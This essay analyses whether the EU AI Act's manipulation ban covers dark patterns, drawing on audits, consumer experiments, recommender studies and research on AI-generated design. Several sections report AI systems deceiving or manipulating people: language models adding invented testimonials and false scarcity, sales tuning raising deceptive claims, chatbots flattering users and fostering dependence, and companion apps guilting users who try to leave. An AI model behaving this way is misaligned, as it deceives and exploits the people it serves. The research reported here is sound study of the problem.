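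The researchers measured the agent's mistakes by having it repeat the 100 audits that people had already done. With the best instructions, it answered 86.7% of the individual questions correctly. It was good at spotting unnecessary steps but found only 40.5% of the cases in which a site hid relevant information, because it often failed to open collapsed sections or notice disguised links. Small changes in the instructions greatly affected its results. When told to act as an auditor but given no examples, it reported more dark patterns, and half of its reports were wrong.

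The agent also failed to finish many audits. The browser software reported success on 89% of the 356 sites, but stricter checks reduced this to 79%. About half of the failures came from crashes or from tests designed to keep out bots. The researchers left these sites out of their rates. If brokers with obstructive websites were also more likely to block the agent, the true rates would be higher.

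### Why the results differ so much

Part of the difference comes from which services each study examined. Mathur and colleagues found that popular shops were more likely than obscure ones to use dark patterns, and their sample included many obscure ones. The Commission's study covered only the most popular sites and apps. A consumer who mostly uses well-known services will therefore meet dark patterns more often than the 11% figure suggests.

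The count also depends on the method, because a person can notice a misleading colour or a tiresome sequence of screens that a program reading text will miss. But people disagree about what they see. Sun and colleagues' two annotators agreed only moderately on their first 20 brokers, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After discussing their differences, they scored 0.74 on the next 20. Some cases remain arguable even after long discussion. For example, a broker that asks for a passport may be discouraging requests, or it may be making sure it doesn't send someone's personal data to a stranger.

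The definition of a dark pattern can matter more than both. Mathur and colleagues would report a rate of 11.1% if they counted every pressure tactic, but 1.6% for the same shops if they counted only the tactics they could show to be false. Singh and colleagues count a cookie banner as a dark pattern if it does not explain what cookies are, which makes almost every banner in the EU a dark pattern. They acknowledge that the law does not always require such an explanation, and it is hard to see how leaving it out would manipulate a visitor who already knows what cookies are.

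Researchers with a longer checklist will find dark patterns in more shops, even if everyone agrees on what counts as each pattern. Suppose there are ten types of dark pattern and every shop has a one-in-five chance of using each type, independently of the others. Researchers who look for one type will flag 20% of shops. Those who check the same shops for three types will flag 49%, and those who check for all ten will flag 89%. If the last group counted only shops that use at least four types, its rate would fall to 12%. Real shops that use one type are probably more likely to use others, which would make the rate rise more slowly as the checklist grows.

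Finally, the percentages depend on which sites are counted. In Singh and colleagues' data, American sites look worse than European ones among sites with banners, but better among all sites that loaded. Sites set cookies too early on 83% of American banners and 44% of European ones. Because few American sites had a banner, the 83% represents 70 sites, or 5% of the American sites that loaded, while the 44% represents 375 sites, or 20% of the European ones. Both comparisons are correct, but the second leaves out sites that track visitors without showing any banner, which may well be the worst.

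The relevant figure for Article 5(1)(a) lies somewhere between 1.6% and 97%. The lower figure covers only messages that the researchers could show to be deceptive, while the ban also covers manipulative techniques that involve no lie. The higher figure is too broad because a design can be annoying enough to appear on a checklist without manipulating anyone. Dark patterns are still common enough on popular services that supporters of the narrow reading cannot rely on their being rare.

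### What the audits leave out

None of these audits measured whether the dark patterns came from an AI system. An auditor who sees a low-stock warning usually cannot tell whether a model chose it for that visitor or a designer wrote it once for everybody. Many of the shops in the 2019 count probably used simple scripts. Mathur and colleagues identified 22 outside companies that supplied shops with ready-made dark patterns, two of which openly advertised features that enable deceptive messages. A shop can buy a false countdown timer from such a company without using any AI. The AI agent in the data-broker audit only checked the brokers' websites and had no part in designing them. Researchers have to test language models directly to find out whether they produce dark patterns.

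Audits also do not measure how many people's decisions change or how much people lose. A timer that every customer ignores counts as much as one that hurries thousands into buying, and a small shop counts as much as a very large one. The nearest thing to a measured consequence is Singh and colleagues' finding that websites that make it difficult to withdraw consent set 25% more cookies on average. This is only a correlation, since a company keen on tracking may do both. It also does not show whether visitors lost money or were harmed in other ways.

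### Experiments on what people choose

The best-known experiment is in Luguri and Strahilevitz's *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). The researchers told participants they had been automatically signed up for an identity theft protection service, which would be free for six months and then charge a monthly fee unless they opted out. To make the bill seem real, the researchers claimed to have worked out each participant's postal address from their internet connection and zip code. Nobody paid anything, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, and the researchers explained the deception at the end.

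In an experiment that Strahilevitz (2022) presented to California's privacy regulator, 11% of people who saw no dark patterns kept the service, compared with 26% of those who saw mild ones and 42% of those who saw aggressive ones. If people who left partway through are counted as refusals, the last two figures fall to 25% and 37%. The drop from 42% to 37% implies that roughly one in eight people in the aggressive group quit the experiment.

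These numbers come close to the ban's test for a changed decision. If 11% would have kept the service anyway, the aggressive design accounts for about 31 of every 42 people who kept it, and the mild design for about 15 of every 26. So even the mild design seems to have changed the decision of more than half of those who kept the service.

Zac and colleagues doubt that the participants believed they would have to pay. No payment page appeared, the first six months were free, and the price made little or no difference to how many people kept the service. The objection is reasonable, but real companies also offer free trials that turn into paid subscriptions, and their customers may give just as little thought to a bill that is months away. The results are a better guide to such offers than to purchases in which people pay at once.

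To test the second case, Zac and colleagues built a website for a fictitious investment product called BeanStocks. They recruited 2,500 people in the UK, supposedly to review the site's design. After the review, a pop-up window invited each participant to invest at least £10. The control group saw equally prominent buttons to proceed or reject. A second group saw a "reject" button in faint grey. A third group had to get past two screens that offered only "accept" or "more information", and a fourth read wording meant to make them feel bad about refusing. The researchers also tried a trick question but discarded the results because of a technical fault.

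In every group, people who accepted then saw the same payment page, where they could choose an amount or cancel. The experiment ended before they finished entering their card details.

| Design of the offer | Clicked to accept | Chose an amount to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 48.8% | 7.9% |
| Shaming language | 55.4% | 11.3% |
| Two screens with no way to refuse | 61.3% | 9.6% |
| Faint "reject" button | 70.5% | 15.1% |

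All three dark patterns led more people to click. At the payment stage, only the faint button still had a clear effect. The result for shaming language was borderline, and the small increase from the repeated screens could easily be due to chance. Zac and colleagues suspect that the repeated screens annoyed people enough to put them off.

Almost four in five of the people who accepted after seeing the faint button backed out when they had to choose an amount on the payment page. This gives some support to the view that motivated consumers can protect themselves, which Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues attribute to sceptics of regulation in *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?* But the faint button still nearly doubled the share of people who committed money, from 7.9% to 15.1%. A shop would value an increase of that size, and an authority could reasonably call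 it an appreciable effect on decisions, although an investment of £10 is far from significant harm.

Zac and colleagues conclude that dark patterns work best when the purchase requires no further steps after the click. Many online shops and app stores already hold their customers' card details, so a single click can complete the sale. On these services, the effect on purchases may be closer to the first column of the table than to the second. The experiment didn't test this directly, and people might click more carefully if they knew they would pay immediately.

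In a preliminary draft, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) report an experiment in which participants installed a browser extension that randomly changed the design of the cookie banners they saw during everyday browsing. Even without dark patterns, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. Hiding options behind an extra click had the largest effect, and purely visual changes had smaller effects. In the BeanStocks experiment, by contrast, a purely visual change worked best. This may be because people see cookie banners so often that they know where to look for the "reject" button, whereas the investment offer was new to them. Together, the two experiments suggest that a dark pattern's effect in one setting is a poor guide to its effect in another.

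Experiments have produced conflicting results about who is most at risk. Luguri and Strahilevitz found that less educated people were more susceptible to mild dark patterns. In the Commission's 2022 study, vulnerable consumers choosing between two digital entertainment packages were more likely than average consumers to choose against their stated preferences. Zac and colleagues found only weak evidence that age, income or education made a difference. Their participants all came from an online recruitment platform and had somewhat higher incomes than the UK population, so the experiment may have missed the people who struggle most with websites. If their result holds more widely, most dark patterns belong under Article 5(1)(a) rather than Article 5(1)(b), because they work on people in general.

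## Manipulative design produced by AI systems

Dark patterns are common, and some change what people choose, but the ban applies only if an AI system deploys the technique. AI can be involved when a language model writes a shop's pages, when a learning system picks the message each visitor sees, or when a chatbot manipulates people in conversation. The deployment requirement is easiest to meet for chatbots and hardest for a page that a model wrote once and a shop then published.

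### What counts as an AI system

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as one that infers outputs from its inputs, operates with some autonomy, and serves explicit or implicit objectives. It may adapt after deployment, and its outputs can influence physical or virtual environments.

Most elements of the Act's definition of an AI system exclude very little. Almost any software on a website influences a virtual environment, and the word "may" makes adaptation optional. The important element is inference, because Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules defined solely by people. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition follow that recital.

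A hand-coded countdown timer therefore falls outside the ban. It would stay outside even if the designer added a rule to show phone users a shorter deadline, because a person would have written that rule too.

The same timer would fall within the Act's scope if the shop trained a model on past visits to predict which deadline would make each visitor buy, and let the model set the timer. Customers might not see any difference, and an authority would probably have to inspect the shop's software to find out whether a model had set the deadline.

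The Commission also excludes very simple statistical methods from its definition of AI, such as predicting a future value from the average of past ones. If a shop tests two banners for a week and a manager keeps the one that sold more, the software has only counted sales, so the ban probably does not apply. Software that keeps learning from its results and changes what it shows is harder to classify. It is closer to reinforcement learning, which the Commission lists as an AI technique, but the simplest versions do little more than compare averages, so a shop could argue that they are excluded too. That argument becomes much weaker once the software uses data about each visitor.

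### Pages written by language models

In *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (2024), Krauß, McGill and colleagues had 20 people use ChatGPT to build pages for a fictional sneaker shop. Half asked for a product overview and half for a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. Each then asked twice for changes that would help the shop sell more of its own shoe or gain more subscribers.

The researchers kept only sessions with neutral requests, which left the design decisions to ChatGPT. Participants could not mention buttons or colours, tell ChatGPT to highlight or remove anything, or use words such as "force".

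Fourteen of the 20 first versions contained no dark patterns. After the two rounds of changes, all 20 contained at least one, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. ChatGPT added discounts, limited-time offers, low-stock messages and testimonials from invented customers. It often explained that urgency or scarcity would make people act faster, but it never warned participants about the finished pages. Only four participants raised concerns when the researchers asked about the social implications.

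The shop was fictitious, so ChatGPT had no real reviews or stock figures to use, and a real shopkeeper might have replaced the invented ones. The study also had no comparison group that asked for two rounds of changes without a commercial aim. Some of the increase may therefore have come from the pages becoming more elaborate, though that does not easily explain the fake testimonials.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deception at Scale*, ran a larger test with four models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3. The models wrote 1,080 parts of shop pages, such as search panels, shopping carts and membership forms. A third of the prompts stated no goal. Another third listed nine business goals, including higher sales and fewer abandoned carts, and the rest listed principles of usable design. People with a background in interaction design then looked for dark patterns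 and counted only those that at least two of them agreed on.

When no goal was stated, 52.5% of the components contained a dark pattern. The share rose to 68.3% with business goals and fell to 46.7% with usability principles, though the fall could be due to chance. The type of component mattered even more. All 72 banners advertising deals contained a dark pattern, compared with 5.6% of search panels.

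These figures do not mean that half of what the models wrote would mislead anyone. Of about 1,060 dark patterns, 226 were colours meant to encourage a click, such as a red or green button. Another 114 were missing information, often a privacy notice that a real shop might display elsewhere on the page. The models had also been told to imitate real shopping sites closely, and an accurate imitation of a site with dark patterns will contain some too. The effect of the business goals is better evidence, because the researchers judged all three groups by the same standard. However, about five sixths of the additional patterns were visual or informational, and relatively few relied on social pressure.

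Chen and colleagues also compare their results with the 2019 count of dark patterns on shopping sites by Mathur and colleagues. Visual tricks and hidden information made up 63.2% of the patterns in the AI-written components but only 5.6% of those on the older sites. The 2019 study searched only text and missed visual tricks, so the difference mostly reflects what each method could find. It doesn't support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that human designers use such tactics more sparingly.

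One possible reason models produce these designs is that they learned from sites that use them. *What You See Is Not What AI Gets*, a 2026 paper on deceptive web pages, argues that software may collect such pages as training data and that models may then reproduce them in new pages, which could create a loop. This is plausible, but it is unclear how much of the problem comes from such a loop and how much from instructions to sell.

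The ban may not cover a page made this way. Once a developer has copied the model's code onto a website, customers see a fixed page that infers nothing, so a shop could argue that the AI system finished its work before any customer arrived. However, Article 3(1) lists content among the outputs of an AI system, and a shop that publishes manipulative content from a model is arguably using the model to manipulate. If this did not count as use, the shop could escape the ban by saving the output to a file.

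The shop has the better argument when a model has only written ordinary code. It would be odd to prohibit one of two identical false timers just because a model wrote its code. The shop's argument fails if a model writes a new sales message for each visitor, because the AI system is then at work while the customer decides.

### Systems that learn which message sells

Many websites could personalise their messages with a bandit algorithm, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing several machines wants to find the one that pays best without wasting too many coins on the others. Similarly, a shop wants to find the sales message that works best without showing the weaker ones too often.

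Suppose that a shop has three messages and that visitors respond to them at the following rates. All the figures are invented.

| Message | Accurate? | Share of viewers who buy |
|---|---|---|
| "Free returns within 30 days" | Yes | 3.0% |
| "Order today for delivery on Thursday" | Yes | 3.2% |
| "Only 2 left in stock" | No | 4.0% |

The algorithm does not know these rates at the start. A simple version would work as follows:

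1. The shop supplies the messages and tells the algorithm to count each sale as a success.
2. The algorithm shows each message to 1,000 visitors. If sales match the true rates, the messages produce 30, 32 and 40 sales.
3. It then shows the leading message to 90% of new visitors. For the other 10%, it picks one of the three at random, in case the early result was luck.
4. It updates the success rates as sales come in, and changes the leader if another message overtakes it.

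With 10,000 visitors a day, about 9,333 now see the false stock warning and 333 see each of the two honest messages. The shop makes about 394 sales a day, compared with 320 if everyone saw the better honest message.

Even if an honest message had led at first by luck, the algorithm would have switched to the false warning after about a month. The warning would still have reached 333 people a day, or about 10,000 in a month. About 400 of them would have bought, compared with 320 of every 10,000 people who saw the best honest message. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

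Nobody in this example has to choose to deceive customers. A marketer might ask a language model for a batch of slogans and load them without checking them. The algorithm has no information about stock, so whether a message is true cannot affect its ranking. Yet on these figures, at least one in five people who bought after seeing the false warning would not have bought after seeing the best honest message.

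A more advanced version, called a contextual bandit, estimates a separate rate for each kind of visitor. The warning might work well on new customers late at night but badly on regular customers, who have seen the same "last two" items for weeks. The system would then show the warning mainly to the people least able to recognise it as false. An inspector who visited the site repeatedly might see only honest messages.

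The shop could prevent this by blocking any stock claim that its database does not confirm. It could also count returned goods as failures, but this would help only if misled customers sent their purchases back.

There is much less evidence about how often this happens. *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* (2026) describes AI that uses feedback to create low-stock labels regardless of actual stock. This shows how such a system could work, but not how many shops have one, and companies rarely publish the records needed to find out. Social media feeds apply similar methods to watch time and clicks.

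Tuning can also change what a language model writes. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained two small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, to win over simulated audiences. In the sales test, the models wrote pitches for real products based on the product descriptions, and another language model played the customers. El and Zou then trained the models on the pitches these customers preferred.

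In their main result for sales, a 6.3% increase came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. A pitch might claim a feature that the product description did not mention. The researchers found the same tendency when they trained models to win votes or attention on social media. It appeared even though they had instructed the models to stay truthful. Like the bandit, the models had apparently learned that some inaccurate claims sell, but they could also invent the claims themselves.

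The main weakness of the experiment is its simulated customers. They read a pitch and made a choice, but they never received the product, found that it lacked a promised feature or told their friends. Real sellers can lose money and reputation when customers discover a lie, which may discourage some lying. A language model may also be persuaded by wording that would not persuade a person. The 6.3% is therefore a poor estimate of what a real shop would gain, but the experiment is still good evidence that tuning for sales can increase deception.

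### Chatbots that manipulate in conversation

A chatbot runs during the conversation itself, so it meets the ban's first condition with little difficulty. It is harder to determine how often chatbots manipulate people.

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral with 660 prompts, each intended to draw out one of six behaviours. They wrote some prompts by hand and used language models to produce the rest. Three language models judged the answers, and human experts reviewed samples. On average, the models showed the targeted behaviour in 48% of conversations.

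| Behaviour | What the judges looked for | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing misinformation, criminal advice or similar content | 55% |
| Anthropomorphization | Suggesting that the chatbot is a person or has human feelings | 35% |
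| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Reinforcing the user's views through even slight dishonesty | 13% |

The averages for individual models ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Models from the same company tended to score alike, which suggests that a developer's choices matter.

The prompts were designed to provoke these behaviours, so the 48% average does not describe ordinary use. Harmful generation fits the ban poorly, since a chatbot that helps a user commit a crime isn't necessarily manipulating that user. Leaving it out, however, would lower the average only to about 47%. The high rate for sneaking may include summaries that changed a text's meaning by mistake, and whether such a change manipulates the reader depends on what changed and why. The results for user retention and brand bias are more relevant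 to commerce.

*DarkBench+*, by Liu, Jing and colleagues, extended the test to nearly 40 models, most of them from 2025, with 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English. The average fell to 28.9% in English and 28.2% in Chinese. The drop may reflect better models, but the researchers also changed the prompts, added categories and excluded refusals. User retention still appeared in 75.2% of the English tests. The rate for anthropomorphization was only 2.1%, so these models seldom posed as human even when they encouraged attachment.

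The closest evidence on 2026 models comes from a broader test, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026). Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, held conversations of up to six turns with simulated users, who tried to make the models fail and changed tactics when a model resisted. The models avoided harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the relevant tests, and in 44.6% of those about psychological effects. They encouraged dependence more often with simulated teenagers than with simulated adults.

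These failures include doing students' work for them and giving medical diagnoses, so the failure rate does not measure manipulation specifically. Still, the failures make it unlikely that the problem has disappeared in newer models. A language model judged the conversations, and human experts agreed with it in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

None of these tests shows whether a real person was influenced. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that manipulation succeeds only when someone changes their view. The ban requires only a likely effect on decisions, but an authority would still need some reason to think that a friendly or flattering answer would affect what users decide.

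*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) studied how 34 regular chatbot users view manipulative chatbot answers. In interviews, the users saw 11 scenarios, each with a manipulative and a neutral answer. The manipulative answers included exaggerated praise, undisclosed favouritism towards a brand and the false authority of a doctor or lawyer.

Participants readily noticed false authority, commercial bias and intrusive questions. They often missed flattery or needless length, or regarded them as normal for a chatbot. Most resisted what they recognised as manipulation, but some accepted or even preferred it because it was comforting, convenient or entertaining. The participants were all under 30 and judged prepared answers with nothing at stake, so older people or people in distress might react differently.

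Recognising manipulation may not be enough to resist it. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on tools that warn users about manipulation in chats, cites earlier research in which people identified manipulative designs and still reported being influenced by them. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist.

Companion apps provide the clearest commercial example. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps, including Replika, Chai and Character.AI. When a user said goodbye, the app answered with an emotionally manipulative message roughly four times in ten. Some messages made the user feel guilty for leaving or pleaded with them to stay. Others hinted at something the user would miss, or described the character holding the user back. One of the six, the well-being app Flourish, did not use these tactics,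 so a companion app can evidently work without them.

The researchers then tested such messages in experiments with 3,300 American adults. Some participants received a manipulative reply to their goodbye and others a neutral one. The most effective replies increased activity after the goodbye up to 14-fold. People who receive a neutral reply usually leave almost at once, so even a large multiple can mean only a few more minutes. Participants stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. The manipulative replies also made participants more likely to say they would leave the app for good.

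These farewells come close to meeting several conditions of the ban. A chatbot sends a message that puts emotional pressure on the user, and some users stay when they would otherwise have left. But a few more minutes of chat is not significant harm. The case would be stronger if an authority could show that such messages, repeated over months, made users dependent on the app. Regulators have acted against some companion apps on other grounds.

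### When nobody planned the manipulation

The farewell study could not establish whether the companies wrote these tactics into their apps or the chatbots learned them. The false stock warning and *Moloch's Bargain* show that tuning alone can produce deception. However, the ban refers to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", and it is disputed whether a technique that emerges from tuning can be purposeful.

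A company would first argue that legislators could have left out the word "purposefully" if they had wanted to prohibit every manipulative technique. The Act does treat a distorting effect as enough, but this concerns people's behaviour and doesn't necessarily remove the separate requirement that the technique be purposeful. The company could add that an algorithm has no purposes of its own. The bandit was optimising for sales and would have selected an honest message if one had sold better.

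A fine of up to 7% of turnover is also severe, and arguably unfair, for something that nobody at the company intended or knew about. The Commission wants authorities to read the prohibitions narrowly. Older definitions of dark patterns support the company as well. Luguri and Strahilevitz, for example, wrote of designers who knowingly confuse users.

Recital 29, which requires no intent to harm, and the Commission's broad reading of "purposefully" both weigh against requiring a human plan. If the law required one, a company could avoid the ban by giving an algorithm a sales target and never looking at the results. A company that read the algorithm's messages would then face more legal risk than one that didn't.

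The tuning is also deliberate, because a company chooses what counts as success, which messages the system may use and whether anyone checks them. The bandit keeps the false warning only as long as it changes what people do, so in that sense the technique serves a purpose, even if no person selected it. Shi and colleagues similarly count manipulative behaviour in chatbots as a dark pattern whether or not anyone intended it, although they were defining the term for a user study, not interpreting the Act.

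In the wording of the ban, "purposefully" clearly applies to "manipulative" but may not apply to "deceptive". If it doesn't, a false stock warning could fall under the ban as a deceptive technique without the authority having to prove purpose. For a pleading farewell that contains no lie, the authority would still have to show that it was purposefully manipulative.

The Commission's reading is more convincing for systems that a company tunes to sell or to hold attention than for isolated accidents. Krook recalls that in 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for the journalist Kevin Roose and encouraged him to divorce his wife. Microsoft had no obvious commercial reason to want this, and nothing suggests that it had rewarded the chatbot for it. By contrast, if a shop's system had shown millions of people the same false warning because the warning sells, company records would show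 what the shop had rewarded and how long it had let the system continue. Once customers had complained, the shop would also find it hard to claim that it did not know.

The Commission's exemption for incidental manipulation depends on suitable precautions, and research suggests that telling a model to behave well may not be enough. Chen and colleagues tested several instructions in a second experiment, which covered six types of component and two models. Dark patterns appeared in 54.2% of components with no added instruction, 48.6% when the prompt told the models to avoid deceptive or manipulative design, and 38.9% when it gave a longer list of human values, such as privacy, informed consent and autonomy. The differences among all the instructions tested could have been due to chance. In *Moloch's Bargain*, deception rose despite instructions to be truthful. A shop would have a better defence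 if it checked what its system told customers, and false claims about stock are among the easiest to check.

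## Recommender systems built to hold attention

Recommender systems clearly count as AI systems, but it is less clear whether they impair people's ability to make informed decisions. A feed might do so if it exploits reactions that people would rather not have, but not if it is just full of things they enjoy, even if they spend the whole evening on it.

### How a feed ranks posts

A social media recommender has far more posts available than it can show a user. For each candidate post, a model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely the user is to take various actions. In the code that X, formerly Twitter, released in January 2026, the model predicts 15 such actions, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post and blocking its author, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*.

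The model learns these probabilities from data. The system then multiplies each one by a weight that the company chooses and adds up the results. Posts with higher totals appear higher in the feed, after adjustments such as stopping one author from filling it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes this scoring method as standard on most major platforms.

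Those weights can change a great deal. In 2023, Twitter gave a reply as much weight as 27 reposts, and a like half as much as one repost, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, an analysis by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. By August 2026, a reply was worth only five reposts (Hutchinson, 2026, *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*). Suppose the model makes the following predictions about how one user will respond to two posts, a bread recipe and a political insult. The example uses real weights and invented probabilities.

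| Action | Recipe | Insult | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 30% | 4% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 2% | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 1% | 3% | 27 | 5 |

With the 2023 weights, the recipe scores 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 1 + 0.01 × 27 = 0.44 and the insult scores 0.85, so the insult ranks first. With the 2026 weights, the recipe scores 0.22 and the insult 0.19, so the recipe ranks first, even though the user and the predictions are the same.

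The real formula has many more terms, and any of them could reverse the order again. In August 2026, copying a post's link had a weight of 20. If the user had a 0.5% chance of copying the link to the insult and no chance of copying the link to the recipe, the insult would gain 0.10 points and return to the top.

A high weight does not necessarily mean that X values an action highly. As JOPR notes in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code, rare actions need larger weights to affect the total at all. X also keeps adjusting the weights. The weight of a like had risen to 0.708 by December 2026, according to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*.

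### Autoplay, infinite scroll and notifications

Other features of an app strengthen the effect of its ranking. Autoplay starts the next video unless the user stops it, so leaving takes more effort than staying. Infinite scroll loads new posts before the user reaches the end of the page, which removes an obvious place to stop. Notifications bring back users who have left.

These features, like a countdown timer, don't need AI, but they work better with a recommender, which can pick the next video to play or the post a notification mentions. An authority would then have to look at the feature and the recommender together.

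The features also affect the data the recommender learns from. If a video keeps playing while someone makes tea, the system may record a long watch and suggest similar videos. Narayanan warns that ranking by passive signals, such as how long people pause on a post, promotes content that they cannot help staring at but would never choose to share.

### Do users get what they want?

Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, and stated preferences, which people report when asked. Engagement ranking relies on revealed preferences.

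Defenders of these systems can argue that people's behaviour shows what they want better than their stated preferences do, so a recommender that holds attention is working well. People tell researchers that they want documentaries and then watch football, which is a legitimate choice. Users also choose whom to follow, and they can scroll past a post or close the app.

Critics reply that the system shapes the behaviour it measures because it decides what people see, and that a quick reaction to a post may be poor evidence that they wanted to see it. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist at Stanford, argues in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that people sometimes engage with posts because they are angry, and that platforms mistake this for a desire to see more. If he is right, the ranking could exploit a psychological weakness, which is typical of manipulative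 techniques as the European Commission uses the term.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of preference on Twitter. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each person: the first ten that the ranking algorithm selected and the ten latest from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it.

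Overall, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, which is tiny given that researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small. But they valued the algorithm's choice of political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's selection as a whole was also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

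The overall result gives some support to the defenders, because a system that mainly exploited weaknesses should have shown people tweets they did not want, but the political result supports the critics. Participants rated only the first ten tweets in each feed, on one or a few days, so neither result shows how people feel about the algorithm after months of use.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each participant from the ten tweets that person had rated highest. It contained less anger and partisanship, but mainly because it left out tweets from political opponents. The share of tweets attacking those opponents hardly changed. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from. A platform with millions might do better, but ranking by stated preferences can still introduce its own bias.

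Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, found a similar mismatch with a different method. They asked 715 American X users about their personal values in autumn 2024 and compared the answers with the values expressed in the posts those users saw. Posts from accounts the users followed tended to reflect their values, but the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with those values.

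404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports a link between the mismatch and replies. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people often replied to posts they disagreed with, and the algorithm seemed to learn more from replies than from more common actions. The study was observational, so it cannot prove that replies caused the mismatch, but the explanation fits the large weight Twitter gave to replies in 2023.

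Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave a similar account in response to the study. He wrote that X knew angry replies were causing people to see more infuriating posts, so it had recently given much more weight to predicted replies to friends' posts. He said this had reduced "ragebait" by an order of magnitude, but gave no data in the remarks 404 Media quotes. If he is right, a company can greatly reduce the problem by changing a few numbers. A company that knew about the problem and didn't change them would struggle to argue that any resulting manipulation was incidental.

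Users can also set weights themselves. In experiments in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), with 141 and 250 participants, people could choose which values their feed should emphasise. These feeds matched their stated values and differed substantially from their engagement-based feeds. This is evidence of a gap between people's stated preferences and those inferred from engagement, but it doesn't show whether people would still be happy with their chosen feed a month later.

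### Self-control

People may also use social media more than they think they should. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) measured this with a randomised experiment on smartphone users (more than 2,000, according to an early draft). They offered temporary payments for using social media less. Participants' use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that social media is habit-forming.

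The researchers also offered people a tool to limit their future screen time. Many adopted it, and it reduced their use substantially. Someone with perfect self-control would not need such a tool. From these results and a mathematical model of habits, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. For someone who spends two hours a day on it, that would be about 37 minutes.

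This is the best evidence that time spent is a poor measure of what people want. Allcott and colleagues also found that people pay little attention to how habits form and are only partly aware of their self-control problems, which matters because the ban concerns informed decisions. But by the same estimate, more than two thirds of use has causes other than self-control problems. Song, a co-author, said in LAist's *How much phone time is too much phone time* that social media adds "tremendous value to our lives".

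The 31% figure also depends on the model and does not measure the effect of ranking. Someone might also check a chronological feed compulsively, for news of friends or to see who has replied. The three economists' policy brief, *Digital addiction* (2026), puts the share at about one third and recommends helping users follow their own long-run preferences. The brief draws on the same kind of evidence, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

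### Experiments that changed the feed

The most direct way to measure the effects of ranking is to assign people different feeds at random. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 active X users in the United States to use a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed, which was the default.

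Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, 82% of those who switched to the algorithm used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who did not switch. Switching to it raised their overall engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made their opinions on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12.

Turning the algorithm off did not reverse these effects. People who moved to the chronological feed became slightly less engaged, but the difference could be due to chance, and their political opinions did not change measurably. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is partly because the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, and they kept following these accounts after the switch.

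This supports the critics' point that behaviour is partly a product of the system, since the algorithm may have suggested many of the accounts that users seem to have freely chosen to follow. This influence also complicates the audit by Milli and colleagues, who acknowledge that the algorithm may have shaped the chronological feed they used for comparison. It may also help explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found no effect on political attitudes when researchers replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, as the participants had already spent years with the algorithm.

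In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the algorithm rather than turn it off. They randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, X and Reddit. Some versions promoted posts that might appeal to both political sides. One of these also demoted insults and outrage, and another added reliable news. A browser extension made the changes for up to six months, from September 2024 to February 2025.

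The alternative feeds reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit but rose by 19 seconds on X. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their well-being did not change.

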